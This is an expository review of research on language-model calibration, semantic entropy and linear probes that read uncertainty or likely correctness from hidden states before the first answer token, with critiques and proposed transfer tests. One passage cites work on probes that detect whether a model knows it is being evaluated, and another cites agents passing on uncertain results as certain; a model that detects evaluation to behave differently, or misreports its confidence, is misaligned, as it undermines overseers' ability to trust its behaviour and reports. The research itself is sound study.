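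Commercial chat models are also poorly calibrated. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, sampled 50 answers per question from each of five such models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On SimpleQA, the models' calibration errors ranged from 0.18 to 0.52. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.835 confidence on these questions but answered 48% of them correctly.

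Part of this gap comes from the method. If two answers are equally likely, the more frequent one in 50 samples will have an average share of about 0.56, because one usually comes up more often by chance. Wang and colleagues removed this bias by choosing the top answer from 25 samples and measuring its share in the other 25. The error fell slightly for all 15 combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-5.4 on SimpleQA, it fell from 0.198 to 0.179. Nakkiran and colleagues choose the top answer and measure its share on the same 50 samples, so their confidence figures are also slightly too high. The bias is too small to explain the tuned models' overconfidence, and the base models have small errors despite it.

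### Why reasoning marks a limit

When base models reasoned step by step, they were underconfident and so poorly calibrated on both mathematics datasets, but they were well calibrated when they answered the same kind of problem immediately. For example, if 30 of 50 reasoned answers to every problem agree on the right number and the other 20 give different wrong numbers, the model's confidence is 60%, but its most common answer is always right. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always correct but often had only a small lead.

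Their explanation is that the model often can't have an answer before it has worked one out. In one GSM8K example, James sends a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the problem is to find how many pages he writes in a year. The solution is 3 × 2 = 6 pages each time, 6 × 2 = 12 pages a week, and 12 × 52 = 624 pages a year. A model that writes out these steps can use each result in the next one. To give 624 immediately, it has to do all the multiplication within the fixed number of layers at the last prompt token.

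Predicting the whole distribution of final answers is harder still. If $r$ stands for a possible text of the reasoning and $a$ for a final answer, then

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

The prompt determines this sum, along with everything else about the model's outputs. But to compute it before writing, the model would need a shortcut that predicts where its possible lines of reasoning end, including those with mistakes. Step-by-step reasoning is useful because it adds computation, and that added computation also makes its outcome hard to predict. The limit on what the model can compute in advance therefore depends on how hard the problem is, not on how long the reply is. For example, a model that writes three sentences about French history before naming the capital may well have had Paris available from the start.

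Poor calibration is only indirect evidence for this explanation. The adapter test, which trains a small addition to the model to give its answer immediately, is more direct. Nakkiran and colleagues ran it on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and all three styles. They held out 2,000 questions for testing. For the reasoning style, the adapter had to give the final answers that the original model would have reached by reasoning, but without writing out the reasoning. For each of the 15 combinations of model and style, they compared the adapter's remaining error with the original model's calibration error.

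The two errors rose together, and both were high in the reasoning style and low almost everywhere else, as the theory predicts. However, the correlation comes largely from the contrast between reasoning and the other two styles, and reasoning differs from them in many ways besides how predictable the answer is. The only other case with high errors was the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences. This case is more informative because the adapter did badly and the model was poorly calibrated without any step-by-step reasoning, though it covers only one model on one dataset.

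A failure in this test is stronger evidence than a success, because an adapter can succeed by moving a later computation to the end of the question. If an adapter still fails, the answer distribution is probably not available in the pre-answer state in an easily usable form. But each adapter went through its data only once, so one trained for longer might have found it.

### Two models with the same outputs

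The calibration results suggest that base models distribute their probability sensibly over answer meanings. The results were similar for short and full-sentence answers. Nakkiran and colleagues take this as support for their view that calibration depends on whether the answer distribution is available to the model in advance, not on the phrasing. The main objection to inferring more from these results is that a model can vary its wording without representing meaning and wording separately.

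Suppose a model answers a question with Paris 80% of the time and Lyon 20% of the time, and words each answer in two equally likely ways. Here are two mechanisms that would produce this:

| Answer | Model that picks the city, then the wording | Model that stores four strings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Paris" | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "Lyon" | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
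| "It's Lyon" | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both models have a semantic entropy of −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50 nats. Their entropy over strings is −2(0.4 ln 0.4) − 2(0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.19 nats. The difference of 0.69 is ln 2, the entropy of a choice between two equally likely wordings. More generally,

$$H(\text{string}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{wording} \mid \text{meaning})$$

This equation holds for any distribution over strings, once we have sorted the strings by meaning. We can therefore split any model's entropy into a part for meaning and a part for wording, whether or not the model itself separates the two.

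No amount of sampling can distinguish the two models, because any set of samples is equally likely under both. They also have the same calibration error. The token probabilities don't distinguish them either, because both models give the first token "Paris" a probability of 0.4, "Lyon" 0.1 and "It's" 0.5, and after "It's" both give "Paris" 0.8.

A real language model could not work exactly like the first one, because nothing random happens before it samples a token. The nearest equivalent would store the probabilities for the cities (0.8 and 0.2) in one part of its state and those for the wordings (0.5 and 0.5) in another. It would then combine them to get the first token. The objection also applies to this version.

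A model would need fewer numbers if it stored answers and wordings separately than if it stored a probability for every string. With 1,000 possible answers and 20 ways to word each, it would need 1,020 numbers instead of 20,000. A fixed table of strings also couldn't handle questions and formats that were absent from training. Both points make a shared store of answers more plausible, but a transformer can also avoid storing every string by computing probabilities for only the next token and working out later tokens as it writes.

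Supporting the reply with outputs would require comparing the model's answers to each question across formats. If both formats draw on the same stored answer, a model that splits 80 to 20 between Paris and Lyon in short answers should keep that split in full sentences. Good calibration in both formats doesn't show that the answers stay the same. Suppose a model answers ten questions in the short format with 90% confidence and gets nine right, then answers the same ten in full sentences with 60% confidence and gets six right. It is perfectly calibrated in both formats, but its top answer has changed on at least three of the questions.

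Changing the format can change the answer. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models the same factual questions in two ways, alone and as one part of a five-part question. In almost every model, the two answers were both right or both wrong in 73–78% of cases, and in the rest only one was right. At 40% accuracy in each format, unrelated answers would match in this way 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²), so the models draw on much of the same knowledge in both formats.

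This comparison changes more than the wording, because in the long format the model must handle several facts at once. Accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also count two different wrong answers as a match, so their figures are weak evidence of whether the answer itself stayed the same. A cleaner test would be to pose one question in both a short and a sentence format, sample many answers in each, and compare the two distributions.

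Even if the short and full-sentence answers matched perfectly, they could come from two separate mechanisms that learned from the same facts. Ruling that out requires evidence from inside the model, such as a linear probe fitted on short answers that works unchanged on full-sentence answers, or a single intervention that changes the city named in every wording.

### Who decides which answers match

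A second objection is that an outside judge, not the model under test, sorts the strings into meanings, so the semantic entropy can change with the judge while the model stays the same. In the example above, the entropy would be 1.19 instead of 0.50 if the judge failed to match "Paris" with "It's Paris" and made the same mistake for Lyon. It would be zero if the judge counted all French cities as the same answer.

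Real judges do mistake differences in wording for differences in meaning. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested entailment models on 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence that names the city as the French capital. The average similarity score was only 0.29, and it was 0.27 for pairs of a full sentence and a bare name. A judge like this would tend to separate short answers from sentence answers. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid much of this problem by first reducing each sentence to its core answer.

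Whether semantic entropy appears to work can also depend on the model used to compare answers. Hoche and colleagues trained a model to recognise when two answers to a question state the same fact. When they replaced the entailment model with this one and changed nothing else, the AUROC of semantic entropy for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA rose from 0.577, which is close to chance, to 0.840.

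More samples don't necessarily make up for an unreliable judge. A judge might match two ways of writing a date but fail to match two names for the same city. *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) finds that when a judge's ability to match answers varies with their meaning, the best possible estimate of semantic entropy improves at a different rate as samples accumulate. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) extends the analysis to judges that wrongly match some pairs of meanings more often than others. Both results concern how well we can measure the spread of meanings, not how a model represents it.

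The model could judge for itself whether two answers mean the same thing. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) does something close to this. It shows several adapted versions of a model pairs of answers, asks whether both give the same answer to the question, and uses the probability of "yes" to group the answers. The grouping is the model's own in one sense, but a model may be able to compare two finished answers when asked and still not use that comparison when it writes. Simply comparing the model's hidden states for the two answers is not enough either, because answers with different meanings can have similar hidden states. Hoche and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.87 between internal representations of contradictory answers that end alike, such as "Paris is the capital." and "Madrid is the capital."

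Another reply is that the groupings are objective enough that the choice of judge doesn't matter. Supporting this requires checking the groupings against human judgments and showing that the results hold when the judge changes. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares machine groupings with those of human annotators pair by pair. It reports questions whose answers all share one meaning separately from questions whose answers have several. This separation is important because a judge that put every answer in one group would get a perfect score on the first kind.

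Agreement among judges would show that the groups are real features of the language, but not that the model organises its answers by them. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues allows any grouping, so a model could also be calibrated on the first letter of its answer. The evidence still lacks a comparison with groupings that cut across meaning, such as the answer's first letter or length. If the model could predict the meaning of its answer in advance much better than it could predict other groupings of similar size and entropy, that would be evidence that meaning has a special role.

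### When the wording depends on the answer

The Paris example assumed that the two wordings are equally likely whichever city the model names. Often they aren't. "NYC" is a way to word only one answer, and a model may write "I think" only when it is unsure. Suppose the model still gives Paris 80% of the time, but hedges more when it says Lyon:

| | Plain | Hedged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 0.60 | 0.20 |
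| Lyon | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The semantic entropy is still 0.50, but the wording now helps predict the answer. The chance of Paris is 0.60/0.65, or 92%, after a plain opening and 0.20/0.35, or 57%, after a hedge. A model that multiplied separate probabilities for cities and wordings would give a hedged Paris a probability of 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28, instead of the 0.20 in this table.

If the opening words vary with the answer, the model needs some information about the answer before it writes them. But that dependence also makes it harder to say that the model stores the answer apart from the wording.

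Hedging seems to be only weakly linked to being wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, both in full and with a key detail removed. For example, one question became "Of which tribe was this chief?", without Geronimo's name. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The wording separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.56, hardly better than chance. When the missing detail forced the models to guess, they hedged only 27.3% of their wrong answers, compared with 22.3% on the complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

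These figures relate hedging to error, which differs from uncertainty because a model can be consistently wrong. Sadi and colleagues also collected only one answer to each version of a question, at temperature 0, so they can't tell whether a model hedges its less common answers more than its usual one. Testing this would require sampling many answers to the same question and comparing how often each is hedged. If the model hedges Paris and Lyon equally often, but hedges more on questions where its answers vary widely, then the wording depends on the model's overall uncertainty and not on the city. In that case, a probe that seems to read uncertainty from the pre-answer state might only be detecting that the model is about to write "I think".

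A defender of the separation can reply that two things can be stored separately and still influence each other. A model might hold its uncertainty in one part of its state, and that part could influence whether it hedges. One test is to tell the model not to hedge and see whether the shares of answers naming Paris and Lyon stay the same. A stronger test would change the model's internal estimate of its uncertainty and check whether the hedging changes too. It would then suppress the hedging directly and check whether the answers stay the same.

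## Predicting uncertainty from hidden states before the first word

A model's hidden states might show how it stores its uncertainty, which sampled answers can't do. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) started this line of work in *Semantic Entropy Probes* by training linear probes to predict semantic entropy from a single pass through the model. They wanted to avoid sampling five to ten answers per question. They used Llama 2 7B and 70B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, all of which are now old.

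### How the probe learns

The questions came from four datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ Open (questions that people typed into Google). For each question, the model wrote one answer by always taking the most probable token, and Kossen and colleagues stored its hidden states. They then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and computed the discrete semantic entropy. The labels come from the model's own samples, so making them doesn't require knowing the right answers.

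The sampling rule affects what the probe learns to predict. At each step, the rule kept only the most probable tokens that together reached 90% of the probability, and at most 50 of them. Suppose a model gives the one-token answer "Paris" a probability of 92% and "Lyon" 8%. Under this rule, the model always answers "Paris", so its measured entropy is zero, though the entropy of its full distribution is 0.28 nats.

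Kossen and colleagues then divided the questions into those with high and low entropy. If $H_j$ is the entropy of question $j$, they chose the threshold that minimises

$$\sum_{j:\,H_j<\gamma} (H_j - \bar H_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{j:\,H_j\ge\gamma} (H_j - \bar H_{\text{high}})^2$$

where $\bar H_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar H_{\text{high}}$ are the averages of the two groups. Take five questions with entropies of 0, 0.33, 1.09, 1.61 and 2.30. A threshold between 0.33 and 1.09 gives a sum of 0.79. Moving it up, to between 1.09 and 1.61, gives 0.86, and the other two splits are much worse. So the first two questions count as low and the other three as high. Splitting the questions into equal halves gave slightly worse results.

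The probe is a logistic regression that computes the score $w^\top h + b$ from the hidden state $h$ and converts it to a probability of high entropy with the logistic function. For Llama 2 7B, $w$ has 4,096 entries and there are only about 2,000 training examples, so the probe could overfit. A penalty on large weights limits this, and the reported results come from questions outside the training set.

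Predicting whether semantic entropy is high or low is easier than predicting its value. The probe has to distinguish questions with one stable answer from questions with many, but it doesn't have to distinguish an entropy of 1.61 from one of 2.30. The threshold between high and low also depends on the model and the questions, so an entropy of 1.09 could count as high in an easy dataset and low in a hard one. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of entropy, so some questions near the threshold are mislabeled by chance, and even a probe that measured the model's uncertainty perfectly would have an AUROC below 1.

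### Before and after the answer

Kossen and colleagues trained probes at two positions. The first was the last prompt token, which gives the pre-answer state. The second was the last token of the model's answer, just before the end-of-text marker, where the hidden state can reflect the one answer the model has written as well as the question.

For short answers, the end-of-answer probes reached AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset, and generally did better in later layers. Kossen and colleagues plot the pre-answer results without listing exact values, and describe them as slightly lower but consistently good. This is direct evidence that uncertainty can be read from hidden states before the first word. The small gap suggests that most of the information the probe uses at the end of the answer is already present at the end of the question.

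It is less clear what the probe detects. In the short format, a model that is uncertain between Naples, Rome and Berlin must already spread its first-token probability over all three, so a probe could predict semantic entropy well by detecting that spread, without detecting anything about meaning. Testing how well first-token entropy alone predicts semantic entropy would help check this, but Kossen and colleagues don't include that comparison.

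Probes on Llama 2 7B had very high AUROCs on BioASQ even in early layers, at both positions. BioASQ is the only one of the four datasets with many yes-or-no questions. Two possible answers allow an entropy of at most ln 2, or 0.69, while ten different answers give 2.30. A probe can therefore do well by recognising yes-or-no questions, which takes little more than detecting an opening "Is" or "Does". Kossen and colleagues think this is the likely explanation, though they don't report the result without those questions. Subtler differences between kinds of question could help the probes on the other datasets too.

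To check that the probe was following the model's entropy, Kossen and colleagues changed the entropy while keeping the questions the same. Their main experiments had left out the passages that come with TriviaQA questions and make the answers easy to find. Adding the passages for Llama 2 7B raised accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9 without the passages, also fell, although the probe had been trained without passages.

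This shows that the probe doesn't respond only to the topic or type of the question, because neither changed. It could still be responding to the presence of a passage. Adding an irrelevant passage of the same length would test this, since the predicted entropy should then stay high. The experiment also used hidden states from the end of the answer, so it doesn't show whether a pre-answer probe would pass the same check. Kossen and colleagues don't explain why the model's accuracy started at 26% here, when the same model scored 64.8% on TriviaQA in the main short-answer experiments.

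On datasets they hadn't been trained on, the probes also detected wrong answers better than probes trained directly on correctness, by 2.2 to 10.5 AUROC points on average, depending on the model and format. Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to read from hidden states because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on the world. This comparison doesn't show how well the probes predict semantic entropy itself on a new dataset.

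Sampling still does better at finding errors. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compares the two methods using averages over several models. On BioASQ, the AUROC was 0.723 for the probe and 0.760 for sampled semantic entropy. The gap was wider on a set of medical questions (0.610 against 0.702), where the probe also did slightly worse than the probability of the answer's tokens (0.622).

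### Short answers and full sentences

The comparison between short answers of about 15 characters and sentence answers of about 100 is important for the question of meaning and wording. Kossen and colleagues could read uncertainty from the hidden states in both formats, before and after the answer. For short answers, the AUROC tended to rise towards the last layers, while for sentences it more often peaked in intermediate layers.

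They suggest this happens because the last layers mainly predict the next token. In a sentence, that token often depends more on grammar or word choice than on the answer, so the last layers may carry less information about the answer's uncertainty. They didn't test this interpretation.

The explanation fits the pre-answer state well, because a short reply starts with the answer itself, while a full-sentence reply often starts with a word such as "The". It fits the end of the answer less well. The next token there is the end marker in both formats, yet the AUROC for short answers still rises towards the last layers. One could test the explanation by letting the model write "The capital of France is" and then probing at "is", where the next token is again the city. If the explanation is right, the peak should move back towards the last layers.

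The shift may also be modest. For their summary results, Kossen and colleagues picked the five adjacent layers with the highest average AUROC in each model. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, these were layers 76 to 80 for short answers and 74 to 78 for sentences. In Llama 3 70B, they were layers 76 to 80 for sentences. Kossen and colleagues don't say which position or prediction target they used to pick these layers, so the layer ranges may not be directly comparable with the curves.

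The two formats differed in much more than the length of the answer:

| | Short answers | Sentence answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | Answer "as briefly as possible" | Answer in a "single brief but complete sentence" |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Five | None |
| Models | Llama 2 7B and 70B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3 Mini | Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B |
| Judge of entailment | DeBERTa, a small specialised model | GPT-3.5 |
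| Training examples | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Examples left out of training | None | For Llama 2 70B, those between the 55th and 80th percentiles of entropy |

Llama 2 70B is the only model in both columns, and even for that model the judge and the training data changed. Any of these changes could produce a difference in AUROC between the formats, and two of them could cancel out and make the AUROCs similar.

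Two features of the design matter more for the separation of meaning from wording. The prompt specifies the answer format, so the pre-answer state can already contain it. Kossen and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each format, so each probe can find uncertainty even if the hidden state represents it differently from one format to another.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. After the short-answer instruction, the first number is the semantic entropy and the second is noise, and after the sentence instruction the two are swapped. Probes trained separately for each instruction would both reach an AUROC of 1, but the short-answer probe would score 0.5 on sentence states, no better than chance.

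### The missing transfer test

To tell such a model from one that stores its uncertainty in the same place for every wording, one would fit the probe in one format and use it unchanged in the other. No published study appears to have done this with semantic entropy and pre-answer states. A good version would go as follows:

1. Ask one model the same questions in both formats, with the same number of solved examples in each prompt.
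2. Sample answers in both formats, group them with one judge, and use one threshold for high entropy.
3. Fit a probe on the pre-answer states from the short format, using some of the questions.
4. Apply it unchanged to the sentence-format states of the remaining questions, and compare it with a probe fitted on sentence states.
5. Repeat the test in the other direction.

If the test questions were also used in training, a probe could memorise which ones had high entropy. Even with separate test questions, a probe could do well using only information about the question. For example, a probe that only detects whether a question is about an obscure painter would do well in both formats.

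The test is therefore most informative on questions whose entropy changes with the answer format. If all ten short answers agree but the sentence answers split into three groups, a probe that tracks the model's uncertainty should give a higher score before a sentence answer, while a probe that depends only on the question should give about the same score both times. Such questions may be rare, so the test would need a large pool of questions.

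AUROC also misses one kind of change. Suppose the sentence instruction adds the same vector $d$ to every pre-answer state. The probe's score before the logistic function becomes

$$w^\top(h + d) + b = (w^\top h + b) + w^\top d$$

If every score shifts by the same amount between formats, the order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same. The same direction would then track uncertainty in both formats, but the scores would differ. Checking whether the scores stay the same also requires comparing the two scores for each question.

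A failure would need a control too, because changing the prompt can make a probe less accurate even when the answer format stays the same. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that a stripped-down prompt lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by an average of 11.1 points across six trivia datasets, on the harder of its prediction targets. If a short-answer probe lost 11 points both on sentence prompts and on a reworded short-answer prompt, the loss would be little evidence that the probe depends on answer wording.

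Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published experiments in *From Signals to Transfer*. They trained probes on standard question sets, most of them with brief answers, and applied them to individual claims in longer texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. The better probes were still useful on these claims and could compete with methods that sample several answers, although their performance varied. But the probes predicted correctness using signals from text the model had already generated, and both the questions and the format changed between training and testing.

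In another experiment, Srey and colleagues had Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B-Instruct answer the same multiple-choice questions with no reasoning, a one-sentence explanation, or longer reasoning. Probes generally worked worst with the one-sentence explanation, even though the answers were no less accurate. The researchers suspect that a short explanation adds stock phrases without much information about whether the answer is right.

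Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, give a result that resembles the two-number example. They trained probes to predict the quality of an answer from hidden states averaged over its tokens. Their measure is 1 for a perfect ranking of answers by reliability and 0 for chance. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B on three short-answer datasets:

| Layer the probe reads | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on summarisation datasets |
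| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Last | 0.54 | −0.14 |

Linear probes trained and tested within a single dataset still worked. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the hidden states still contain the information but encode it differently from one dataset to another. Probes on the middle layer also transferred much better than probes on the last, as one would expect if the last layers depend more on wording. Summarising an article is a different task from answering a trivia question, so the result can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of the task. But it shows why good results from probes trained separately on each dataset are weak evidence for a common store.

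If a probe trained on one format fails on another, one could train a single probe on both. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) shows how much this can help probes meant to detect whether a model is being evaluated. An ordinary probe classified 94.5% of everyday requests as evaluations once they had been rewritten in a benchmark format. Training on pairs that varied the format independently of the context cut this to 7.2%. For uncertainty, success with mixed training would show that one direction works for both formats. This is weaker evidence than transfer, because the training picks out a direction that suits both. Testing the mixed probe on a third format, such as answers written as newspaper headlines, would partly address this weakness.

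Results on outputs suggest that the result of the transfer test may differ between models. *UNCLE* (2025), a benchmark with matching short and long questions, tested models that had been trained on short answers alone to express uncertainty. In long answers, Llama 3 then expressed uncertainty about 43.5% of the facts in question, and Mistral about 0.6%. This evidence isn't conclusive, because what a model writes about its uncertainty can differ from what its hidden states contain.

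### Probes in code generation and agents

Later work has applied the idea beyond trivia. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, used it for programming, where two programs can look different and do the same thing. They sampled several solutions to each problem and grouped them by behaviour, using symbolic execution, which works out what a program does for whole classes of inputs. They then trained probes to predict whether the entropy over these groups was high or low:

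| Model | AUROC before the code | AUROC after the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.62 | 0.88 |

For two of the three models, the uncertainty was much harder to read before the code than after it, whereas Kossen and colleagues found only a small gap for factual questions. Writing a program, like step-by-step reasoning, involves many decisions that the model may not have made by the end of the prompt. But Llama shows the opposite pattern, and the experiments were small. The probes were also small neural networks that read three layers at once, so they could compute more of the uncertainty estimate themselves than a linear probe could.

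Rakasi and colleagues then tried using the pre-answer probe to decide how the model chose tokens. When the probe predicted high uncertainty, the model switched from taking the most probable token to a slower method. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the share solved rose from 39% to 42% for Llama but fell from 81% to 77% for Qwen and from 61% to 55% for DeepSeek. These changes amount to one or two of the 31 test problems. On 155 harder tasks from BigCodeBench, two models did worse and the third solved one more task, a gain of 0.65 points.

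These losses don't show that the probe estimated the uncertainty wrongly, because the slower method may have been bad at fixing uncertain code, and high entropy isn't the same as error. The probes' predictions correlated at only −0.196 to −0.475 with whether the code passed its tests. Running the tests and retrying after a failure improved every model on both sets of problems.

A pre-answer state is harder to define in agents, which use tools such as web search over several steps. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worry in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that an agent may pass on an uncertain result as if it were certain. They had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answer questions that require combining several facts. The model wrote a search query, read the results and gave an answer. They ran this process 20 times per question, computed the entropy of the final answers, and trained probes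 to predict whether that entropy was high. They report strong AUROCs, which improved in later layers, and show them in a plot.

They took the hidden states while the model was writing its final answer, so the result doesn't show that the uncertainty was readable beforehand. The sampling also differs from that of Kossen and colleagues, who sampled ten answers to one prompt. The 20 runs of an agent may use different queries and read different web pages, in which case they no longer share a state when they reach the answer. The entropy covers uncertainty about what to search for as well as what to conclude. A pre-answer probe for agents could therefore read the state before the query, when both are still open, or the state before the final answer, when the search is over, and the two readings would measure different things.

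In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small "student" model on the sampled answers of a larger one. Given a prompt, the student predicts a distribution over answer meanings, rather than a single number, before the larger model writes its first answer token. The entropy of that distribution is the uncertainty estimate. Predicting the distribution is closer to what the original view requires than predicting entropy alone, because two questions can have the same entropy and entirely different answers. However, training a student to make this prediction doesn't show that a simple function could extract the distribution from the larger model's hidden state.

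Some researchers also use probes to speed up text generation. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and a large one checks it, usually token by token. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) instead trains a predictor on hidden states to estimate the probability of a draft's meaning, so that the large model doesn't have to reject a draft just because of its phrasing. The paper supports this with a two-dimensional map in which hidden states with similar probabilities lie close together. Such a map can show that the hidden states contain this information, but it doesn't test whether the predictor would still work if the prompt asked for a different style of answer.

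As the method has spread, the name "semantic entropy probe" has been applied to different methods. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, the probe with that name combines the hidden state before the answer with the one at the end of the answer, and it is trained on correctness labels. A good score for this probe is therefore not evidence that semantic entropy can be read from hidden states, or that anything can be read from them before the first word.

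## Whether the probes read the model's uncertainty or the question's difficulty

A probe can predict semantic entropy by recognising the type of question, as it probably did with the yes-or-no questions in BioASQ. The same doubt applies to a larger family of probes, which predict from the pre-answer state whether the model's answer will be right. They may detect the model's own uncertainty or the question's difficulty, which a reader with no access to the hidden states could often judge from the text.

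Correctness is an imperfect stand-in for uncertainty, because a model can be consistently wrong. But labelling correctness takes only one answer per question and an answer key, so researchers have tested probes that predict correctness on many tasks and against many baselines.

### Predicting success before the first word

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, put trivia questions from TriviaQA to six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models always took the most probable token, and the researchers marked each answer right or wrong. Their probe needs no iterative training. It averages the pre-answer states of the questions the model got right ($\mu_+$) and of those it got wrong ($\mu_-$), and scores a new state by its position along the line between the two averages:

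$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the averages. If the average were (2, 1) for right answers and (0, 1) for wrong answers, a state of (1.5, 3) would score 0.5, on the side of the right answers. Its second number wouldn't affect the score, because that number is the same in both averages. On real states, 160 questions were enough to find a fairly good direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of about 48,500.

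Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested whether the probe needed the model's hidden states by also training predictors that used only the question's text. These predictors received an embedding of each question, a vector of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text, and learned from the same right-or-wrong labels as the probe. On new TriviaQA questions, the better predictor slightly outperformed the probe. The probe's accuracy on TriviaQA is therefore no evidence that the model registers its own uncertainty.

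In the transfer test, the probe's TriviaQA direction, used without refitting, beat the best baseline by 5 to 18 AUROC points on questions about which country a city is in, by 10 to 22 on people's birth years, and by 28 to 39 on sums such as 5 plus 2. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the text-only predictors had relied on accidental features of trivia questions. This is plausible, but the classifiers also differed. The probe used the difference between two averages, while the text-only predictors used logistic regression or decision trees, which can fit the quirks of a dataset more closely. Applying the difference of averages to the embeddings as well would show how much of the gap comes from the classifier.

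No method predicted success well on the word problems of GSM8K. A direction fitted on trivia may be the wrong one for mathematics, since probes trained on mathematics do better. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained such probes on one of the last few prompt tokens. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe's average AUROC on three mathematics datasets was 0.84. A classifier given only the question's words, weighted by how distinctive they are, reached 0.64, and the question's length alone gave 0.61. But for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, length predicted success better than the probe did (0.73 against 0.68). On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the word-based classifier reached 0.86, close to the best probe's 0.91.

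Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, also used LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved 40.1% of 444 tasks at its first attempt, and a linear probe on the pre-answer state predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. To remove the effect of length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line relating each number $h_j$ in the hidden state to the prompt's length $n$ and subtracted it:

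$$h'_j = h_j - (a_j + b_j n)$$

A probe on what remained still reached 0.842, so length explains only a small part of the result. But length is a poor measure of difficulty, and LiveCodeBench has easy, medium and hard tasks. If each level made up a third of the tasks, and the model solved 80% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium and 10% of the hard (40% overall), a probe that recognised only the level would have an AUROC of 0.82. Di Cicco did not compare the probe with the difficulty level or with a classifier that reads the task, and the results of Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that such a classifier would do well.

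### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

For a fixed model, the prompt determines how likely the model is to answer correctly, so its chance of success is itself a property of the question. The useful distinction is between information an outside reader could get from the question's text and information that depends on the model. For example, two questions might ask for the birthplaces of equally obscure painters when the model happens to have learned only one of the answers. A reader could not tell from the text which answer the model has learned. If the model has attempted to retrieve the birthplace by the end of the prompt, its hidden state may differ between the two questions. A probe that separates many such pairs must be using information about the model.

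Lugoloobi and colleagues compared difficulty for students with difficulty for the model on about 4,000 mathematics competition problems. Each problem had a difficulty score estimated from the results of secondary school students. The researchers trained some probes to predict this score and others to predict how often the model's own sampled answers were right. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the predicted order is perfect and 0 means there is no relation.

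| What is predicted, and from which model | Linear probe | Words of the question | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students' difficulty, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Students' difficulty, GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Model's own success, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Model's own success, GPT-OSS-20B with low reasoning | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Model's own success, GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

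The probes predicted how hard students find a problem much better than they predicted how often the model solves it. Any correctness probe could therefore use ordinary difficulty as a signal. Some of the gap may come from the labels, because the success rates for GPT-OSS-20B were estimated from only five answers per problem.

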